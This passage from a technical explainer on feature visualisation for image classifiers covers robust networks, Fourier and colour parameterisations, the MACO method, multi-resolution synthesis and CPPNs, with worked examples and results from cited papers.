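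The robust network produced recognisable features, and the same unit produced the same concept from different starting images. The test photographs that excited the unit most also showed that concept. The ordinary ResNet-50 produced images that looked meaningless and often resembled the starting point. Engstrom and colleagues also tried random jitter and rotation on an ordinary VGG16, which they found gave the best images of the ordinary networks. This improved the images, but they were still much harder to make out than those from the robust network. The evidence is all visual, and they did not ask outside viewers to identify the features.

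Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, maximised class scores on a robust ResNet-50 and obtained fairly realistic images of many ImageNet classes. They compared these with images from BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time:

| Images | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |
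| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 |

The Inception Score is high when a standard classifier labels images confidently and with variety. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so a high score is expected. FID is more informative here, and BigGAN's FID was far better.

These images also depended on photographs, not just the classifier. Each started from a blurry random image drawn from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the class. The optimisation then stayed within a distance of 40 from that image, or about a tenth of the range per pixel value. Much of the colour and rough layout therefore comes from the photographs, so the starting image acts as a mild image prior. The experiments that Engstrom and colleagues started from noise avoid this problem.

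In the same paper, Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier only to tell horses from zebras, then tried to turn zebras into horses by raising the "horse" score. The edits did not work as expected, because the classifier appeared to associate horses with blue sky. This failure is a defect for image editing, but it is useful for interpretability because it helps show what the classifier learned.

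### Whether the noise belongs to the network

Engstrom and colleagues used the same procedure to make images from two ResNet-50s, which have the same strides and pooling and differ only in their training. Activation maximisation therefore does not have to produce the noise, and the architecture alone does not explain it, although untrained networks with max pooling also have noisy gradients. An ordinary network responds strongly to patterns that mean nothing to people. In another test, they changed a photograph slightly until the ordinary network's activations in the last layer before the class scores nearly matched those for a quite different photograph. With the robust network, they could not do this without moving far from the original.

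When a regulariser removes the noise from an ordinary network's image, it also hides a real property of that network. Engstrom and colleagues add that it is difficult to separate the effect of any prior from that of the model, and argue that robust networks avoid this problem because their visualisations need no prior.

I find this only partly convincing as an answer to the original question, because the prior now comes from how the network is trained. The clean images explain the robust network, not the standard one, and the two perform differently. The robust network classified 57.9% of ordinary ImageNet test images correctly, against 76.1% for the standard one. Under attack, the figures were 35.2% and 0.1%. Someone who needs to explain an ordinary classifier already in use learns little from a robust substitute.

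Researchers only partly understand why adversarial training cleans up the gradient. In the linear account of adversarial examples by Goodfellow and colleagues, changing every pixel by at most ε can shift a linear unit's response by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. Training on the worst case therefore acts as a penalty on this sum, which pushes small gradient entries to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and ε shrinks, training selects one of the most accurate classifiers that minimises a combination of the average gradient sum and a measure of complexity. In the paper's measurements on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, robust networks had smaller and sparser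 gradients, as the theory predicts.

This does not account for the 2019 images, because Engstrom, Santurkar and their colleagues limited the L2 size of the change, not the change to each pixel, and Lunk and colleagues found that L2 training did not make gradients sparser. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) summarises another account, in which a classifier trained to be more robust to changes leading away from real images than to changes among them must have gradients that point roughly along the real images. That paper uses a robust network as a guide when explaining a different classifier. This adds a second trained network, and its contribution is again difficult to separate from the classifier's.

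Later work extends the 2019 result to newer networks. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, on adversarial examples. Optimising a noisy grey image to match a piece of text gave mainly noise with ordinary CLIP, but clearly recognisable features described in the text with the robust version. Photographs reconstructed from the activations of a robust version of DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, often had a pattern of square patches. The pattern probably comes from the way the network divides its input, so the architecture can still affect the image after robust training.

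The same paper found that averaging over several transformed copies of the image produced meaningful images even from ordinary CLIP, though the robust models' images were clearly better. It also notes that the averaged activations are not those the network computes for any single image. Random transformations have the same limitation in general, because the optimised image reflects the unit's average response to altered copies, which the network does not compute in normal use. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) also reports high-quality edits of photographs for networks without robust training, using image coordinates, transformations and penalties but no generator.

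Readable images can also make a robust network seem more human than it is. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 images, each designed so that two of four robust classifiers confidently disagreed about it. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time (48.6–51.3%) on the images made to distinguish it from another. The average had to be near 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with each choice. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, are more informative. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

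## Optimising in Fourier and decorrelated colour coordinates

Smoothness penalties and random transformations change the objective that the program maximises. A program can also keep the same objective but adjust different variables, such as the shared brightness and difference in the earlier two-pixel example. The 2017 recipe in *Feature Visualization* is based on this idea.

### Same objective, different image

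Suppose the program adjusts a list of numbers z, and a matrix M turns them into pixels, x = Mz. If g is the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, then the gradient with respect to z is Mᵀg, and a step of size η changes the image by

η · M Mᵀ g

Changing the coordinates is therefore equivalent to multiplying the gradient by M Mᵀ, which is called preconditioning. With shared brightness and difference as the coordinates, this turned the gradient (2, −1) into (1.03, 0.97).

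If M can produce every image, the best images stay the same, but the search moves at a different speed in each direction. If there are several local optima (images that no small change improves), this can also change which one the search reaches. The starting points that lead to an optimum form its basin of attraction.

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) gives a toy case in which two numbers, x and y, should each minimise (z² − 1)², which is lowest at 1 and −1. From x = 0.5 and y = −0.1, gradient descent takes x to 1 and y to −1. If x = s + a and y = s + b, where s is shared, the result changes. Gradient descent initially pushes x by 1.5 and y by −0.4, so s receives their sum, 1.1. The net push on y is then 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so y rises, and both numbers end at 1. All four combinations of 1 and −1 are still solutions, but gradient descent now reaches the ones where x and y agree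 from more starting points. The article uses this effect to make a series of images that shift gradually from one neuron to another while features such as eyes stay in the same place.

### Waves of equal energy

Olah and colleagues suggest optimising in coordinates that are uncorrelated and have equal variance across photographs. Pixel values are far from this, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Fourier coefficients, which set the height and position of each wave in an image, are much closer. They are uncorrelated if the correlation between two pixels depends only on how far apart the pixels are.

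The coefficients still differ in size. In photographs, the energy of a wave falls roughly as 1/f², where f is its frequency, so its height falls roughly as 1/f. Olah and colleagues scale the frequencies to have equal energy. The image is

x = F⁻¹(b ⊙ z), with b(f) = 1 / max(f, 1/N)

where z holds the coefficients, ⊙ multiplies each one by its weight b, F⁻¹ adds up the waves, and N is the width of the image in pixels. This is the formula in the source code of Visual, a feature visualisation library for the PyTorch framework. The maximum in the formula avoids division by zero for the average brightness, which has f = 0. In a 224-pixel image, the lowest non-zero frequency is 1/224, with a weight of 224. The highest frequency along one axis is 1/2, with a weight of 2, so the coarsest wave gets 112 times the weight of the finest. For the finest diagonal checkerboard, f is about 0.71 and the ratio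 is 158.

How much this slows the fine waves depends on the optimiser. With plain gradient steps, the weight multiplies both the gradient with respect to z and the resulting change in the image, so the coarsest wave would gain 112² = 12,544 times as much as the finest for the same image gradient. Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, for 2,560 steps at a rate of 0.05. Under Adam, a coefficient whose gradient keeps the same sign moves about 0.05 per step, whatever the gradient's size, so the weight multiplies only the change in the image. Over a whole run, the finest wave can grow about as much as the coarsest can in its first 23 steps.

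Adam on plain pixels would move every pixel by about 0.05 per step, even where the gradient is tiny. This is roughly the steepest direction if we measure the size of a step by its largest change to any pixel, and Olah and colleagues found that following that direction increases high frequencies.

### Uncorrelated colours

The red, green and blue values of a pixel are also correlated, because pixels in photographs differ mostly in brightness. Olah and colleagues measured this correlation on the training images and removed it with a Cholesky decomposition, which finds a triangular matrix C such that C Cᵀ equals the measured covariance. The program then adjusts three uncorrelated numbers per wave and multiplies them by C to get red, green and blue.

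The code in circulation uses a slightly different matrix. Both Visual and *Optimization Visualization* (2021), a script that the programmer ryanholbrook partly adapted from the library Olah and colleagues released with their article, contain these values:

| | Brightness | Red against blue | Green against red and blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Green | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
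| Blue | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.03 |

This matrix is not triangular, and its name in the code suggests a singular value decomposition. The difference matters with Adam, which rescales each of the three numbers separately, but would not matter with plain gradient steps, which depend only on C Cᵀ.

The matrix's columns have lengths of about 0.46, 0.13 and 0.06, so a step of the same size changes brightness far more than hue. The matrix implies a correlation of 0.91 between red and green and 0.79 between red and blue. If a unit's gradient in RGB points only towards more red, a plain gradient step in these coordinates raises red, green and blue in the proportions 1 : 0.91 : 0.82, which mostly brightens the image and tints it faintly red. A saturated red can still appear if the gradient keeps pointing that way. The matrix is a small image prior, since its values come from photographs, but it is the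 same for every unit, so it cannot make an image for "orange" more orange than an image for "lemon".

Finally, the program passes each colour value through a sigmoid function, which maps it to a number between 0 and 1. This bounds the pixel values, so the method doesn't need a penalty on large ones.

Some evidence for these coordinates comes from style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another by matching network activations. Almost everyone uses VGG for this because other networks consistently work poorly. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports attractive results from a network that had previously failed, after replacing pixels with scaled Fourier coordinates. The method also used random transformations, which some earlier attempts did not, so the coordinates may not explain all of the improvement.

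### Blurring and normalising the gradient

Blurring the gradient before each step, an older trick that *Feature Visualization* credits to Øygard (2015), has a similar effect to changing coordinates. It multiplies each wave's gradient by the blur factor m(f) introduced with the smoothness penalties, which is equivalent to giving that wave a weight of √m(f) in the coordinates. Under a blur of width 1, a wave that repeats every eight pixels still grows at 73% of the coarsest wave's speed, compared with 1/784 of it under 1/f weights and plain gradient steps. A blur therefore holds back only the finest detail and does little to favour the overall layout, which may be why Baust and colleagues got only fine detail when they smoothed the gradient alone.

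Laplacian-pyramid normalisation comes from Mordvintsev's 2016 notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*. It splits the gradient into frequency bands, from coarse to fine, divides each band by its typical size so that all bands have a typical size of 1, and adds them up again. Olah and colleagues describe this as a kind of adaptive learning rate in the same stretched coordinates. Mordvintsev found that it changed the images radically, and the Fourier method grew out of attempts to explain why.

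### A regulariser or a faster search?

Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the new coordinates regularise the image or only speed up the search. Gradient descent without them seemed to keep improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that it is slow and would eventually reach the same result. But with all other regularisers turned off, the new coordinates still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

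Both can be true, as the earlier unit with the weights 3, −1, 3, −1, 1, −3, 1, −3 shows. Its best image is the checkerboard, which excites it twice as strongly as the broad shape does. Suppose the program writes the image as p times the broad shape plus 0.1q times the checkerboard, and clips the result to the allowed range. The gradient is 8 for p and 1.6 for q, and q is scaled by 0.1, so at first the broad shape grows 50 times as fast as the checkerboard. If the step size lets the broad shape reach full strength in 100 steps, the checkerboard needs about 10,000 steps to replace it. The best image is still the checkerboard, but a run stopped after 1,000 steps gives the broad shape with a faint checkerboard on top.

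For this unit, the coordinates change only the speed of optimisation, and stopping early turns that into a regulariser. In a deep network, which has many local optima, the coordinates can also change which optimum the search reaches. In practice, the number of steps is therefore part of the regulariser, and two groups that use the same coordinates for different numbers of steps may get different amounts of fine detail.

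### Fixing the height of every wave

If the coordinates only delay the growth of high frequencies, a strong enough gradient will bring them back. Fel and colleagues suspect this is why the 2017 method fails on very deep networks. In *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), Øygard had already suggested that "structural noise" might build up over many layers until it overpowers the image. Fel and colleagues responded with MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), which prevents high frequencies from growing at all.

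Each Fourier coefficient is a complex number r·e^{iφ}, where the magnitude r is the height of the wave and the phase φ sets where its peaks fall. Changing only the phases can produce a very different image. For example, the four-pixel rows (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) consist of the same waves at the same heights, with the peaks in different places.

MACO sets every height to its average over natural images, in this case ImageNet, and optimises only the phases:

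φ* = argmax over φ of E_τ[ L(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))) ], with r = the average of |F(x)| over photographs x

As before, L is the unit's activation and τ is a random transformation. MACO fixes the heights of the waves, which halves the number of values to optimise and makes several penalties redundant. The sum of squared pixel values depends only on these heights, and so does the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, if opposite edges of the image count as neighbours. Both sums are therefore the same for every image MACO can produce, and there is no penalty weight λ to tune.

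The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the average heights r once, and give every wave a random phase between −π and π.
2. Build the image from the heights and phases, add random noise of up to ±0.1 to each value, then cut out a random crop, covering a quarter of the image on average, and resize it.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the phases, and move the phases along it.
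4. Add the absolute size of the gradient at each pixel to a running total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 256 steps, then build the final image.

The running total of the pixel gradients becomes a transparency map, which fades out the parts of the image that hardly affected the activation. The map takes almost no extra computation, because backpropagation already computes these gradients to reach the phases. It is useful because every wave has to appear at its full height, even if it doesn't affect the unit. A wave with no effect keeps its random phase and adds clutter.

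Fel and colleagues wanted to avoid learned generators because they think a generator's contribution can't be separated from the network's. Their method still contains an image prior, since its Fourier magnitudes come from photographs. This prior is much weaker than a generator because the magnitudes are the same for every unit and don't specify any shapes.

MACO fixes the magnitude rather than the phase because experiments have shown that people recognise objects more by phase than by magnitude. However, one of the five studies that Fel and colleagues cite, by Guyader and colleagues (2004), describes rapid scene categorisation in its title as "an amplitude-based process". A network might also differ from people. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) tested this inside image classifiers by combining the phase of one image's activations with the magnitude of another's.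 Destroying the phase reduced accuracy to chance, although the magnitudes still held measurable information about the image. But in a ResNet, the class information later moved into the average of each channel, which the final pooling layer reads. The results support the idea that phase matters to classifiers, but they concern hidden activations, whereas MACO fixes magnitudes in the input image.

### How MACO scored

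Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 Fourier method and with optimising pixels directly. They made 500 images per method and network, each maximising one ImageNet class score. MACO used only its two transformations, and the other methods used ten. They computed three automatic scores:

- The plausibility score is the distance from an image to the nearest photograph of its class, measured in the activations of the network's intermediate layers. Lower is better.
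- FID is again lower when the images are more like photographs.
- The transferability score is the accuracy with which six other classifiers recognise the intended class. The table gives the average of the six.

| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| | Pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID | MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
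| | Fourier | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| | Pixels | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |
| Transferability (%) | MACO | 81 | 64 | 91 |
| | Fourier | 40 | 40 | 38 |

MACO did best on every score. It improved FID by only 2% to 8% over the Fourier method, and on FlexiViT the Fourier method was slightly worse than plain pixels. The gain in transferability was much larger. Other networks recognised MACO's class-maximising images from ResNetV2 as the intended class 91% of the time, against 38% for the Fourier method.

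These scores favour MACO partly by construction, because its images have the average spectrum of ImageNet photographs and two of the scores measure how much the images resemble such photographs. Transferability is more independent, but it rewards features that classifiers share, so an image that faithfully shows an unusual feature of one network will score badly. All three scores apply only to class outputs, so they provide no evidence about hidden units. Fel and colleagues accept that no single score is sufficient. In their human study, people predicted the networks' preferences better with MACO images than with Fourier images.

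### What a natural image costs in activation

Fel and colleagues then removed parts of MACO one after another, using FlexiViT, and measured the class score that the images reached:

| Version | Class score | FID | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.12 | 211.0 | 571.7 |
| Without transparency map | 5.05 | 208.1 | 617.9 |
| Also without crops | 8.18 | 299.2 | 680.1 |
| Also without noise | 11.7 | 324.5 | 707.3 |
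| Fourier method | 3.22 | 259.0 | 673.3 |
| Fourier method, no transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 | 735.9 |

(The FID and plausibility of MACO on FlexiViT differ from those in the main comparison, and Fel and colleagues do not explain why. It is safest to compare numbers only within each table.)

Removing the transparency map changed little, as expected, because that step comes after the optimisation. Removing the crops and the noise raised the target class score from 5.12 to 11.7, which would multiply the odds of that class by about 700 if the other class scores stayed the same. The images that look most natural are therefore far from the ones the network responds to most strongly.

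The table also shows that fixing the heights helps little without the crops and the noise. Without any transformations, MACO had a worse FID than the Fourier method, 324.5 against 312.5, and only a slightly better plausibility score. Its class score was almost the same, so rearranging waves of natural height could excite the network nearly as strongly as using waves of any height. With the crops and the noise, MACO reached both a higher class score and a better FID than the Fourier method with its ten transformations.

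Which end of the trade-off is better depends on the question. Excluding patterns that no photograph contains is reasonable for finding out what in ordinary photographs excites a unit, but not for finding out everything the unit responds to. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that an image may have to leave the natural spectrum to reveal spurious features, which are patterns that a network relies on although they aren't part of the object. Such an image would score worse on their own metrics. A classifier might learn, for example, to recognise a class by a fine stripe pattern that a particular scanner left on the training images. If the stripes are stronger than the average photograph's detail at that frequency, MACO cannot draw them at full strength.

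More generally, the best phases for a linear unit are the phases of its own weights, and MACO ignores how large those weights are at each frequency. The eight-pixel unit's weights combine the broad shape with a checkerboard twice as strong. A second unit could combine the same broad shape with a checkerboard of strength 0.02, and would barely respond to fine detail. MACO would produce exactly the same image for both units if it started from the same phases and used no transformations. Deep networks are not linear, but the wave amplitudes in a MACO image still carry no information about the unit, because they are set in advance.

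The constraint still leaves some of a network's quirks visible. Fel and colleagues saw phantom objects in images from a vision transformer and attributed them to the network's insensitivity to hue, which probably results from the colour changes commonly applied to training images. They also found that images became more abstract as networks became more complex, so natural spectra did not solve the readability problem in general.

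*Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes MACO as probably the latest advance in this line of work, and adapts feature visualisation to produce baselines for testing explanation methods. These tests often delete part of an image and fill the gap with a neutral baseline, such as black. For its baseline, the paper instead optimises an image until the input to the network's last layer is zero, so that the image carries no information for the classifier but still looks fairly natural to it.

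### Several resolutions at once

One can also favour coarse structure without a Fourier transform, by building the image from layers of different resolution. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, write a 224×224 image as

x = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

where P_r is a small colour image of r × r pixels, the sizes run from 1×1 to 224×224, and "resize" enlarges each one to 224×224. The tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The program optimises all the layers at the same time.

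This is the shared number s from the toy example on a larger scale. Suppose the two pixels of the unit 2x₁ − x₂ share one coarse value and each also has its own fine value. The coarse value receives the sum of the gradients, 2 − 1 = 1. Each pixel moves by its own gradient plus this sum, so the first moves by 2 + 1 = 3 and the second by −1 + 1 = 0. Their average brightness grows three times as fast as it would in pixel coordinates, while the difference between them grows at the same speed. In the full-size image, one pixel of the 8×8 layer covers a block of about 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The 784 gradients add up if they agree, which moves the whole block together, and cancel if they alternate in sign like a checkerboard.

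The 224×224 layer alone can produce any image, so the parameterisation acts as a preconditioner, whereas MACO imposes a hard constraint. The preference for coarse structure also depends on stopping optimisation early, and Fort and Whitaker take only 100 steps of plain gradient descent. Their images had a power spectrum close to the 1/f² of photographs, although the method does not fix the spectrum.

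Fort and Whitaker applied this to CLIP, maximising the match between the image and a text description. They used three CLIP models together and 32 copies of the image per step, shifted by up to 56 pixels and with added noise. The results include recognisable volcanoes, city scenes and national flags, and they conclude that models trained only to match images with text hold much of the knowledge needed to generate images. No trained generator was involved, so the content has to come from CLIP.

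The images need more caution as evidence of what CLIP responds to. Optimising against CLIP tended to produce pictures with the description written in them. Fort and Whitaker suppressed this by giving the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight, and they gave phrases such as "octane render" a positive weight to improve the look. The negative weight hides a real property of the model, its sensitivity to written words. Using three models also favours whatever the three have in common, though Fort and Whitaker found that one was enough.

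The only evidence for the layered coordinates themselves is one visual comparison. Optimising pixels gave noise, adding transformations and several models gave some structure, and adding the layers gave a natural-looking image. Fort and Whitaker report that neither the layers nor the transformations were sufficient alone, which agrees with MACO's ablation. Some CLIP models gave bad images for no obvious reason, and Fort and Whitaker have no complete theory of why the method avoids adversarial patterns. Preconditioning at least partly explains it, since it accounts for coarse structure appearing first.

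Earlier work had already built images from low-resolution pieces. Lucent, the PyTorch version of Olah and colleagues' library, includes a function that enlarges a small grid of numbers into an image, a method described there as similar to a Laplacian pyramid. The more recent *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* raised the resolution in stages instead of optimising all resolutions together.

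*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses Fort and Whitaker's method for 448×448 images, adding layers from 8×8 upwards to a base image. The stated reason is that unconstrained optimisation finds patterns that exploit quirks of one model and transfer poorly to others. This suits a study of representations in general, but a method chosen for transfer is less suited to explaining a single network, because it tends to leave out quirks that are part of what the network has learned.

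## Pixel-coordinate networks

Fourier coordinates and layers of different resolution can still produce any image, so they affect the result only by making some images easier to reach. A pixel-coordinate network rules most images out. It is a small neural network that takes the position of one pixel and returns its colour:

(x, y) → (r, g, b)

A program draws a picture by running this network once for every position on a grid. All positions share the same weights, so changing one weight alters the whole picture. Researchers usually call such a network a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN).

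### From breeding pictures to gradient ascent

CPPNs come from research on artificial evolution. Stanley (2006), in *Exploiting Regularity Without Development*, modelled them on the development of embryos. Chemical gradients in an egg first mark out the main axes of the body, and later stages build finer patterns on top. Stanley left out the growth and wrote each stage as a function of the coordinates. A Gaussian of x gives a pattern with left-right symmetry, and a sine of y gives one that repeats, like the segments of an insect. Feeding a symmetric function into a periodic one gives two sets of segments that mirror each other. The fuller account, *Compositional pattern producing networks* (2007), emphasises that the value at one point never depends on the value at another.

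Stanley evolved these networks with an algorithm that started from networks with no hidden nodes, added nodes and connections over the generations, and gave each new node a random function from a fixed list. People chose which of the resulting pictures would have offspring. Visitors to the website Picbreeder later bred pictures together in the same way.

Gradient training came later. Karpathy's *ConvnetJS demo* (2014) fixes the network's layout and trains its weights to reproduce the colours of one photograph. Deeper networks did this much better than shallower ones with the same number of weights. Other researchers had evolved CPPNs that generate the weights of a larger network, but backpropagation then adjusted only the larger network, as *Convolution by Evolution* (2016) points out. That paper introduced a differentiable CPPN. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* trained the CPPN to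 maximise a unit's activation instead of matching a photograph, which made it a tool for feature visualisation.

### How the gradient reaches the weights

The activation L depends on the pixels, and the pixels depend on the CPPN's weights θ. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂θ = Σ_p (∂L/∂x_p) · (∂x_p/∂θ)

where p runs over all the pixel values. The first factor is the ordinary image gradient that every other method in this field uses. The second is the change in a pixel when a weight changes. The program backpropagates from the unit to the pixels, continues through the pixels into the CPPN, and changes only the CPPN's weights.

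The eight-pixel unit with weights 3, −1, 3, −1, 1, −3, 1, −3 shows what this does to an image. With the pixel positions numbered −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5, 7, the simplest possible CPPN is colour = a · position + b. The gradient for b is the sum of the unit's weights, which is 0. The gradient for a is the sum of each weight times its position, which is −48. The checkerboard has twice the amplitude of the broad shape, but it contributes only −16 to this gradient, compared with −32 from the broad shape, because most of the checkerboard's terms cancel.

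Gradient ascent therefore produces a ramp, brightest on the left and darkest on the right. Stretched to fill the range from −1 to 1, the ramp gives an activation of 6.9, compared with 8 for the broad shape and 16 for the checkerboard. The noise is gone, but the image now has a soft slope that isn't in the unit's weights. The slope comes from this CPPN, which can draw only ramps.

### A network with 8,451 numbers

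The supplementary notebook of *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* uses a larger CPPN to visualise channels of GoogLeNet. It works as follows:

1. The coordinates x and y run from −√3 to √3, which gives each a standard deviation of 1.
2. Eight hidden layers compute 24 weighted sums each.
3. After every hidden layer, each sum a becomes two numbers, arctan(a)/0.67 and arctan(a)²/0.6. The divisors keep the typical size of both near 1.
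4. The output layer computes three sums, and a sigmoid function turns them into red, green and blue values between 0 and 1.
5. Adam adjusts the weights at a rate of 0.005 for up to 512 steps, with no random transformations.

| Layer | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 2 × 24 = 48 | 24 | 72 |
| Each of the next seven | 48 × 24 = 1,152 | 24 | 1,176 |
| Output layer | 48 × 3 = 144 | 3 | 147 |
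| Whole network | | | 72 + 7 × 1,176 + 147 = 8,451 |

A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, about 18 for each adjustable parameter in the compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). The CPPN cannot produce every image, however long the optimisation runs, whereas a Fourier parameterisation has about as many adjustable parameters as the image has pixel values.

The output weights start at zero, so the sigmoid returns 0.5 everywhere and the first image is uniform grey. On the first step, only the output layer gets a nonzero gradient, because the gradients for earlier layers are multiplied by the output weights, which are still zero. The other weights start at random values, so two runs on the same unit can give different pictures.

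### Why neighbouring pixels share a colour

Adjacent positions in a row of 224 are 2√3/223 apart, or about 0.016. If a colour value changes by 1 per unit of x, a moderate slope in this network, neighbouring pixels differ by less than 2% of the full range.

For a pixel value to jump from 0.2 to 0.8 between neighbouring pixels, the input to the sigmoid has to rise by 2.8 over a distance of 0.016, a slope of about 180. First-layer weights start at a typical size of 0.7, and Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.005 per step, or at most about 2.6 over 512 steps, so no single weight gets near 180. The CPPN can reach such a slope only if several layers multiply it. If each layer doubles the slope, four layers multiply it by 16 and eight layers by 256. This probably explains why *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* found finer detail in pictures from deeper CPPNs.

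A CPPN can draw a sharp edge much more easily than a checkerboard. An edge needs only one steep change in the output, along any curve where a hidden value stays constant, while a checkerboard needs 223 reversals, one pixel apart, in every 224-pixel row. The total-variation penalty depends only on pixel differences, but the CPPN discourages the checkerboard far more than the edge. CPPN images can therefore have crisp outlines without noise, which blurring cannot achieve.

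The activation function also affects how easily a CPPN can draw fine patterns. With a sine node, it could draw fine stripes using a single large weight, if the optimiser could find that weight. Having few weights therefore doesn't by itself prevent fine patterns. The notebook uses arctangent, which doesn't repeat, so the network has to build stripes from many separate bends.

### Coarse shapes come first

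In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network with six layers of 256 nodes to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, ranging from 5 to 50 cycles over the input range. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as high as the slowest. They then changed the trained weights slightly at random, and this distorted the fast waves much more than the slow ones. Only a small share of possible weight settings express fine detail, so gradient steps take longer to reach one.

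For a CPPN, a calculation from the Fourier method shows why. Let J be the matrix of all the values ∂x_p/∂θ, and let g be the image gradient. A small step of size η on the weights changes the image by about

η · J Jᵀ g

J Jᵀ g has the same form as M Mᵀ g for linear coordinates, except that J changes as the weights change. The entry of J Jᵀ for two pixels is large when the same weights move both in the same direction, as they do for close neighbours. J Jᵀ therefore spreads the gradient at each pixel over the pixels around it.

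*Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) uses the neural tangent kernel, J Jᵀ, to predict how fast a coordinate network fits an image. The error can be split into components that the kernel only scales, each by its own factor λ. After t steps at learning rate η, each component has been multiplied by about e^(−ηλt). Because λ falls quickly as frequency rises, the network learns fine detail very late or never. For shallow, very wide networks, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that learning time grows with the square of the frequency, so a wave ten times as fine takes 100 times as long. Learning time grows at the same rate for Fourier coordinates with 1/f weights under plain gradient steps.

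Tancik and colleagues also measured the effect by training a network with four layers of 256 nodes on a quarter of an image's pixels and testing it on the rest. For photographs, the peak signal-to-noise ratio was 19.32, or a typical error of about 11% of the full range. When they first passed the coordinates through sines and cosines of random frequencies, the ratio rose to 25.57, an error of about 5%. For images of text, which have many fine edges, the same change reduced the error from about 12% to 3%. Activation maximisation depends on the smoothness of a plain coordinate network, which is a fault in graphics.

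These results only partly support the explanation, because they concern networks that reproduce a fixed target, mostly with ReLU nodes (which output zero for negative inputs). The notebook's CPPN has no target and uses arctangent nodes, and *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) links the preference for low frequencies to the choice of activation function. Tancik and colleagues add that their approximation holds for plain gradient steps but not for Adam, which the notebook uses. However, the formula η · J Jᵀ g does not depend on a target, so it holds for any image gradient, including the gradient of a unit's activation.

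The CPPN's own runs fit this account. In the videos that accompany *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, the major patterns appear first and fine details emerge later. The number of steps is therefore part of the regulariser, as it is with Fourier coordinates.

### Any resolution, but no new detail

The CPPN accepts any coordinates, including positions between the original pixels. The notebook fits pictures at 224×224 and can then draw them at 800×800 on a finer grid. Stanley described this property as infinite resolution.

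The larger picture has nearly 13 times as many pixels, but the colours of the additional ones come from the CPPN's interpolation, not from the network under study. Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez (2019), in *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis*, compare CPPNs to vector graphics, which never become blocky when enlarged but don't gain detail either. An enlarged CPPN image looks more precise than a 224×224 image from another method, but it contains no more evidence about the unit.

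### What the CPPN leaves out and puts in

Tesfaldet and colleagues also tested the notebook's architecture by adjusting a CPPN's weights until its image produced nearly the same activations in VGG-19 as a given photograph. The photograph contains all the detail, so anything missing from the CPPN's image is due to the CPPN or the optimiser.

The CPPN failed to reproduce part of a honeycomb with many fine edges, and it smeared patterns such as paisley and tiger fur. Its average error was 1.6 × 10⁵, compared with 1.07 × 10⁵ for a new version that returns a set of 10 × 10 waves for every pixel instead of one colour. When imitating textures, the original CPPN tended to leave large areas of constant or slowly changing colour, and for a texture of bubbles it captured little more than the colour scheme. The new version filled such areas with a pattern that repeated every ten pixels, which was also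 an artefact.

Like a total-variation penalty, the CPPN can turn the fur that a unit responds to into a smooth patch. A viewer is less likely to notice this in a CPPN image because the outlines are still crisp.

The CPPN also adds its own style. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* describes the images as vaguely reminiscent of light-painting, in which artists shape beams of coloured light with prisms and mirrors. The curved bands and glowing edges come from composing smooth functions of x and y. Readers can easily mistake them for features the unit responds to, especially when the unit does respond to curves, as many units that detect eyes, wheels or fur might. The article found that the number of layers, the number of channels, the activation function and the normalisation all strongly influence the look. Ha (2016), in *A Diamond is Forever*, shows this influence most plainly by drawing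 abstract pictures from CPPNs with random weights and no objective. Replacing some of the hyperbolic tangent nodes with softplus or sine nodes changes the character of the pictures.

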